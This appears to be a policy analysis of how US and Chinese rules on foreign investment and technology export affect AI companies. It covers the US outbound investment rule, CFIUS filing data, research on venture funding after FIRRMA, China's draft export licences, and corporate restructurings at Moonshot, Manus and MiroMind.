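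Suppose the Gulf fund prefers Saltmarsh. The American outbound rule binds any Americans who work at the fund, but not the fund itself. In one of the U.S. Treasury Department's examples, an American on a foreign company's investment committee breaks the rule by voting to buy shares in a Chinese developer of quantum computers, knowing that an American could not lawfully make the purchase. An American accountant who only checks the figures does not break it, nor does a committee member who stays out of the decision. The Gulf fund could therefore complete a deal that the American fund could not, as long as its American decision-makers took no part.

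### A licence without shares

In the last variation, an American company pays Saltmarsh for a copy of the weights and runs the model on its own servers, without buying shares, lending money or joining a venture. Under Treasury's guidance, the current outbound rule doesn't cover licensing contracts unless the parties use them to evade it. If Saltmarsh added warrants, which would let the American company buy shares later, the deal would include a contingent equity interest and the prohibition would apply again.

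The proposal is less clear. According to National Law Review's *US Treasury's COINS Act Proposal Would Broaden AI Investment Prohibitions* (2026), Treasury indicates that licensing contracts generally fall outside the programme, but it does so in connection with pharmaceuticals. Holland & Knight reports that the proposal would exempt contracts secondary to a covered deal unless they transfer technology or technical knowledge, and that Treasury has asked for comments on what "contractual arrangements" should include. A plain licence that brings Chinese weights to the United States is probably safe, because it involves no investment and sends no expertise to China. That would be much less certain if the American company also sent engineers to improve the model.

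Under China's rules, dropping the shares makes the deal harder. Saltmarsh must register the transfer before it hands over the weights. It would also need an export licence under the draft list, because the customer would run a restricted model on its own servers abroad.

The location of the weights could reverse this answer. If Saltmarsh had trained the model in Singapore, with code written there, and had never kept a copy in Hangzhou, no restricted technology would seem to leave China. But if Hangzhou engineers wrote the training code, Saltmarsh might have exported restricted technology when it sent the code to Singapore. The draft does not explain to what extent a model would still count as Chinese after such a move. An exclusive licence to everything Saltmarsh had made might also lead China's review office to treat the deal as a purchase of the business.

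An American laboratory that licensed the same weights to a company in Singapore would have no comparable capability threshold to check, but officials can still intervene. KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using two of its most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The restrictions were later lifted, but a foreign customer that had just paid for access could not have found them on any list.

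## How have these rules affected foreign investment in AI?

Official counts would not include the investment lost if the American fund gave up on Saltmarsh. Researchers have to estimate how much would have been invested without the rules. The best estimate so far concerns American inbound screening after 2018, and it suggests that venture funding fell by considerably more than the amount of Chinese investment lost. Nobody seems to have published a comparable estimate for the newer rules on AI, but the Chinese developer Moonshot has raised billions of dollars since the Manus order.

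### Venture funding after the 2018 law

Chinese investors already invested regularly in American startups when Congress passed FIRRMA, the law that extended CFIUS reviews to some minority stakes. They took part in 21 venture investments in 2010 and 407 in 2016 and 2017, according to *Chinese venture investments in the United States, 2010–2017*.

*Should Governments Restrict Foreign Investments in Startups?* (Paine, Townsend and Xu, 2025) reviews the research on the law's effects. Its main figures come from a working paper by Paine, who compared industries the law affected with a control group of other industries.

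| What changed after the law | Compared with | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Start-ups funded by Chinese venture firms | Control industries | About 39% fewer |
| Start-ups that received any venture funding | Control industries | About 10% fewer |
| Investment in American start-ups by American firms that used to invest alongside Chinese ones | The same firms' investment outside the United States | About 29% less |

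The control group helps separate the law's effect from other influences on investment. If Chinese investors had pulled back because of a weaker economy at home, they should have cut investment in both groups of industries by roughly the same proportion. But the control group cannot account for a shock that mainly hit the industries affected by the law, such as new export restrictions on semiconductors.

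The 10% fall is more surprising, because Chinese investors had taken part in only about 10% of funding rounds in these industries. If 39% of those rounds had disappeared and other investors had not changed their behaviour, the total would have fallen by about 4%. More than half of the decline therefore seems to have come from other investors funding fewer start-ups.

Paine attributes this to venture firms working in groups. American firms that had often invested alongside Chinese ones cut back the most. Some of what the Chinese investors offered was also hard to replace. For example, American biotech start-ups with a Chinese investor were 22% more likely to register a drug trial in China. Start-ups that had relied on Chinese backers had trouble raising their next round, especially if a long time had passed since the last one. Some suspended drug projects or licensed them to other companies.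 Crosignani and colleagues, whose work the review cites, found that American firms that stopped selling to Chinese buyers because of chip export controls similarly struggled to find new customers.

The review gives no sample size or margin of error for these figures. The 29% figure compares what a firm did at home with what it did abroad, so a firm that moved money from Boston to London would make the fall look larger than it was. The law first required filings in industries that included biotechnology, semiconductors and telecommunications, so the results are only indirect evidence about AI. They probably apply better to a company like Larkfield, which might depend on two or three investors, than to Anthropic, which can raise $30 billion in a single round.

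The law may also have achieved some of what Congress wanted. Before it, American and Chinese biotech companies working on similar therapies tended to progress together if they shared a Chinese investor. Afterwards that link weakened and the Chinese companies fell further behind. Paine and colleagues also describe a study by Akcigit and colleagues (2024) of foreign companies' investments in American start-ups from 1976 to 2015. After such an investment, patenting in the start-up's field rose in the investor's home country, and Chinese investments produced two to three times the average spillover.

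Whether preventing these spillovers is worth the lost investment depends on their security cost, which nobody can measure. In Akcigit and colleagues' model, higher barriers to foreign corporate investors are better if that cost equals 2.3% of GDP, a figure they based on historical US spending on nuclear deterrence. If the cost is more modest, lower barriers are better.

### Ten years of CFIUS filings

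CFIUS's figures are more recent, but they count only the deals that investors brought to it or that its staff found. This table shows some of the annual totals CFIUS publishes.

| Year | Notices | Declarations | Investigations | Notices withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 172 | None | 79 | 27 |
| 2017 | 237 | None | 172 | 74 |
| 2020 | 187 | 126 | 88 | 29 |
| 2022 | 286 | 154 | 163 | 88 |
| 2024 | 209 | 116 | 116 | 49 |
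| 2025 | 207 | 140 | 114 | 61 |

Investigations and withdrawals more than doubled in 2017, the year before FIRRMA passed. Officials were evidently treating deals more strictly under the old law, so some investors may have pulled back before the new one. This makes it harder to say when tighter screening began to affect investment.

Total filings fell by about a fifth between 2022 and 2025, from 440 to 347. Congress made no comparable change to the screening law in those years, but the Federal Reserve raised interest rates from near zero to above 5%, which made deals more expensive to finance. Higher interest rates are a more likely cause of the fall than screening, although the filing counts alone are not enough to prove it.

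Investors from Japan, the United Arab Emirates and Canada had the most transactions before CFIUS in 2025, counting each transaction once. Chinese investors filed the most notices, 33, but that count includes every refiling, so a difficult deal can appear two or three times.

None of these figures separates out AI, because CFIUS sorts companies by standard industry codes, such as software publishing and computer systems design. CFIUS also warns against reading its sector figures as trends in foreign investment. The figures for Gulf investors have the same problem. Emirati investors filed 22 notices in 2023, 21 in 2024 and 18 in 2025. Saudi investors filed none in 2023, six in 2024 and four in 2025. Qatari investors filed no notices and one declaration in 2025.

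Over the same period, Gulf state funds bought stakes in several leading American AI laboratories. CFIUS filings did not rise as this investment grew, probably because many of the stakes are too small and too passive for CFIUS to review. The public figures do not suggest that screening has limited Gulf investment, but they cannot show how many investors accepted weaker rights to avoid a review.

Some companies keep out foreign investors without being ordered to. The Business Times' *China investors being shut out as some American AI firms, including SpaceX* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that some American AI companies barred Chinese investors from their stock market listings. CFIUS normally has no power over small, passive share purchases like these.

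### American money in Chinese AI

American venture investment in China fell from $32.9 billion in 2021 to $9.7 billion in 2022, according to the data company PitchBook. The order behind the outbound rules was not issued until August 2023, so the rules cannot explain most of that fall. China's crackdown on its own technology companies, its pandemic lockdowns and rising American interest rates are better explanations. Investors may also have been anticipating new rules. The American firm Sequoia announced in June 2023 that it would separate from its Chinese arm, now called HSG.

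The outbound rules cover venture-stage investment, the kind that mattered most for AI. Georgetown's CSET found that more than 90% of American investment in Chinese AI companies in recent years came at this stage, according to Nikkei Asia's *China AI startups draw early funding from U.S. investors*. A current total is hard to find, partly because private companies rarely publish who invested how much. Treasury counted about 100 outbound notices but gave no dollar value, and there is no earlier count for comparison.

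Americans may also learn less if this investment stops. Qiu uses records of individual deals to show that what American venture firms learn from investing in foreign start-ups reaches other American companies through the firms' investment partners. The study covers foreign start-ups in general, and Chinese AI companies may share less with their investors than other start-ups do.

Chinese developers have meanwhile raised large sums. Moonshot raised $2 billion at a $20 billion valuation in May 2026 and $3.5 billion at a $35 billion valuation in July, and reportedly closed another round at a valuation of about $50 billion in October, according to the investment research company Sacra. All three rounds came after officials reportedly told Moonshot not to take American money without clearance.

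These valuations don't show that the controls were harmless, because Moonshot was growing so fast. Its annual recurring revenue rose from $200 million in April to $300 million in June, according to The Straits Times' *China's Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026), and wallstreet-online's *50 Milliarden* puts it at $1 billion in August. Investors were paying about 100 times revenue in the spring and no more than about 50 times in October. Tighter rules could have contributed to that decline, but the multiple often falls as a young company grows. The published figures also don't separate foreign money from Chinese money.

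### Caught between two governments

Morgan Lewis argues that conflicting American and Chinese rules now trap companies founded in China. On the American side, pension funds and other institutions that invest in venture firms ask them about their exposure to China, and the firms tell start-ups with Chinese origins to cut their ties with the country. Chinese officials then see a company taking technology out of China that it developed with Chinese engineers and public support.

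Before April 2026, a start-up that had made this move could argue that it was no longer Chinese under the American outbound rule. According to the firm, the Manus order weakened that argument by showing that China still had power over such a company, so American officials could treat it as Chinese. Each government's claim would support the other's, and no corporate structure would fully satisfy both.

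Manus is good evidence for the first part of this argument, since it moved to Singapore to reassure Americans and China then treated the move as an attempt to escape regulation. The last step is a prediction by lawyers, and the American rule does not clearly support it. Under that rule, whether a company counts as Chinese depends on factors such as its owners, directors, headquarters and revenue, but not on China's view of the company. The October 2026 proposal would add a test for people in China who can direct a company's policies, but a government's power to block a sale would not clearly meet that test. Treasury's only published penalty concerned an investment in a Shanghai company that had never left China.

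Fear of these rules might still deter investors. A venture fund expects to make money by selling the company or listing it on a stock exchange. If China can cancel the sale, the fund has less reason to invest, even when American law allows the investment. Morgan Lewis notes that minority investors are especially exposed because they bear the loss but rarely control how the company responds to regulators.

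### What companies did after the Manus order

If no structure satisfies both governments, companies should choose a side or split in two, and several have done one or the other.

Moonshot has been moving its ownership back to China from a "red-chip" structure, in which investors hold shares in an offshore company that controls the Chinese business. In May, Teleborsa's *Moonshot AI prepara l'IPO a Hong Kong* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that Moonshot planned to dismantle this structure and let foreign investors keep their stakes through a joint venture. By November it had nearly finished, according to wallstreet-online, which cites The Wall Street Journal. Moonshot was buying back the shares in its Cayman Islands company, and investors could then put the money directly into the Chinese one. Its rival StepFun had already made the change.

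This arrangement shows how the two countries' rules can conflict. An American who sold shares in the Cayman company and reinvested in the Chinese one would seem to be making a new private investment, which the outbound rule might prohibit. The Next Web's *$20bn Kimi developer Moonshot abandons VIE structure for HK listing* raises the further question of whether Moonshot will have to convert its dollar funding into renminbi equivalents. That could affect Western investors' rights.

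But Moonshot's main reason for moving home seems to have been its planned stock market listing. According to The Decoder's *First Chinese AI startups are reportedly ditching offshore structures*, China's securities regulator had indicated that companies based offshore might find it harder to get approval, partly because of the Manus deal and partly because officials were worried about money leaving the country. Moonshot has filed confidentially for a Hong Kong listing, according to The Information's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO*. It also considered a second listing in Shanghai. Ruberry (2026), in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing*, attributes this to its need for cash and to a queue of companies waiting to list in Hong Kong.

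A Hong Kong listing would also allow some American investment in Moonshot again. The outbound rule exempts publicly traded shares, so Americans who are barred from buying a private stake in the company could buy its listed shares.

Moonshot is also still seeking foreign customers. It has had a Singapore company since 2023, and in October 2026 it advertised a job there to build up sales and partnerships, according to China Money Network's *China’s Moonshot AI Expands to Singapore with New Sales Role Listed* (2026).

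MiroMind split its business instead. Chen Tianqiao, who made a fortune in Chinese online games and lives in California, has put $100 million into the company, which has more than 60 scientists in cities including Singapore, Tokyo and Seattle. The Straits Times' *Chinese billionaire overhauls AI start-up, which has scientists in Singapore* reports that Chinese officials contacted Chen's team in March and warned against moving technology out of the country unilaterally. Chen responded by barring the Chinese and overseas businesses from sharing information or code, and by limiting transfers of staff, data and assets between them. He compared the split to "cutting off our own limbs", but said that it satisfied the officials.

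MiroMind's separation of its overseas business is the best evidence against the claim that no structure can satisfy both sides, though so far it covers only one side. The company planned to seek its first outside money in the second half of 2026, and American investors will have to decide whether the overseas business is separate enough. The separation is also a serious handicap for an AI laboratory, because a researcher in Seattle cannot use a training method that a colleague in China has just got working.

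Hindustan Times' *China’s AI entrepreneurs are trying to leave the country* reported in December 2026 that Chinese start-ups were still moving to Singapore, but more discreetly. More of them have both Chinese and foreign founders, which probably helps to keep Chinese ownership below the American rule's 50% threshold. Some founders arrive with little more than an idea and give up Chinese state grants to build everything abroad. Because they take little Chinese technology with them, China has a weaker claim over what they later sell. The conflict therefore seems hardest on companies that grew up in China and then tried to leave. The article gives examples rather than a count, so it doesn't show whether departures have risen or fallen since April.

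Chinese investors have replaced some of the foreign money at both Moonshot and Manus. The food delivery company Meituan led the round that valued Moonshot at $20 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *China’s Moonshot AI Seeks $30 Billion Value in New Funding Talks* (2026). Forkast calls the Chinese state the "primary underwriter" of the industry and points to an $8.8 billion national AI fund. That description is an exaggeration for Moonshot, at least, because its investors include Tencent, Alibaba and several private venture firms as well as the state-owned China Mobile.

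### Time, homework and the risk of a reversal

Investors face different costs under each kind of rule. The table's judgements about predictability rest mostly on the wording of the rules and on what lawyers say about them, because hardly anyone has measured predictability.

| | Waiting time | Predictability | What the investor must find out | Risk after closing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFIUS review | 30 to 45 days for most deals, about 90 for many others | Most deals clear, but officials can consider almost anything | The target's technology and data, and the buyer's own ties | Low after clearance, open-ended if nobody filed |
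| US outbound rule in force | None | Good if the company will disclose its compute | Compute, intended uses and Chinese ownership | Treasury can force a sale |
| US outbound proposal | None | Good for obvious AI developers, poor for companies that adapt others' models | Whether the company develops AI, and who controls it | Treasury can force a sale |
| China's security review | Up to about 150 working days | Poor, with no published reasons | Where the technology, staff and data came from | Officials can reverse the deal |
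| China's draft export licences | Up to 45 working days in two stages | Good for model size, poor for rankings | Size, compute, rank and training data | Depends mainly on other laws |

Investors can wait longer than the official time limits. CFIUS reports that US government shutdowns paused its deadlines for more than 120 days in total. Investors elsewhere usually face shorter and easier reviews. A&O Shearman's *Navigating In The Dark* (2026) finds that most assessments take less than three months, and that in half of the countries it studied, governments cleared more than 98% of deals without conditions.

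Although CFIUS clears most deals, an investor whose deal is one of the exceptions can lose a lot. Five years after China's Suirui bought the American company Jupiter Systems, CFIUS ordered it to sell the company and to destroy or sell all the source code developed in the meantime. The Justice Department has since sued Suirui for allegedly missing the deadline to sell. Five years is a long time in AI, where a laboratory as prominent as DeepSeek was founded only in 2023. A buyer that acquired a similar laboratory at its founding could lose everything it had built there since.

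China's review carries a similar risk with less warning, because officials have rarely used it in public. *No more middle ground* (Tao, 2026) names only two earlier known cases, from 2005 and 2018. Neither involved AI, and one was a dispute over a maker of construction machinery, so investors can learn little from them about how officials will treat a language model.

To prepare for such a review, Morgan Lewis advises investors to trace a company's technology and engineers back to their origins, which a Singapore start-up's corporate records may not show. The firm also suggests making deals conditional on approval from regulators on both sides. The advice is sensible, but law firms earn fees from the work they recommend, and they describe the burden without measuring it.

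### Do clear thresholds reassure investors?

The main commercial argument for thresholds is that they give investors the clear rules they often say they want. The Investment Company Institute asked Treasury for predictable outbound rules, and Global Times defended the Manus order by saying that clear limits would reassure law-abiding investors. The venture capital firm a16z (2018) had earlier warned that FIRRMA would have unintended consequences. It also argued that start-ups' own interest in protecting their secrets was the best safeguard. This claim is weak because a start-up may gain from a deal that creates security risks for everyone else.

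Clear rules should save legal work, but the evidence that they increase investment is weak. FIRRMA's first mandatory filing rules applied to critical technologies in 27 industries, each with an official code that lawyers could quickly look up. Venture funding still fell, by more than the loss of Chinese money could explain. Investors had lost their partners, and a clearer definition would not have brought those partners back. A vaguer law might have reduced funding even more, but nobody has tested that.

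The American outbound investment rule has had numerical compute thresholds since January 2025, and a start-up below them with no sensitive uses could take American money freely. According to Morgan Lewis, investors still pressed companies of Chinese origin to leave China, because the institutions backing the investors worried about any link to the country. If so, investors were uneasy even about deals that the thresholds clearly allowed.

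China's draft thresholds have existed only since October, so it is too early to judge their effect. Moonshot's valuation more than doubled between May and October while private guidance from officials still limited its access to American money, which suggests that investors care more about the business than about the wording of the rules. A clear threshold can also deter buyers, since a foreign company that hoped to buy Moonshot can now see that Kimi K3 is large enough to fall under the draft export list.
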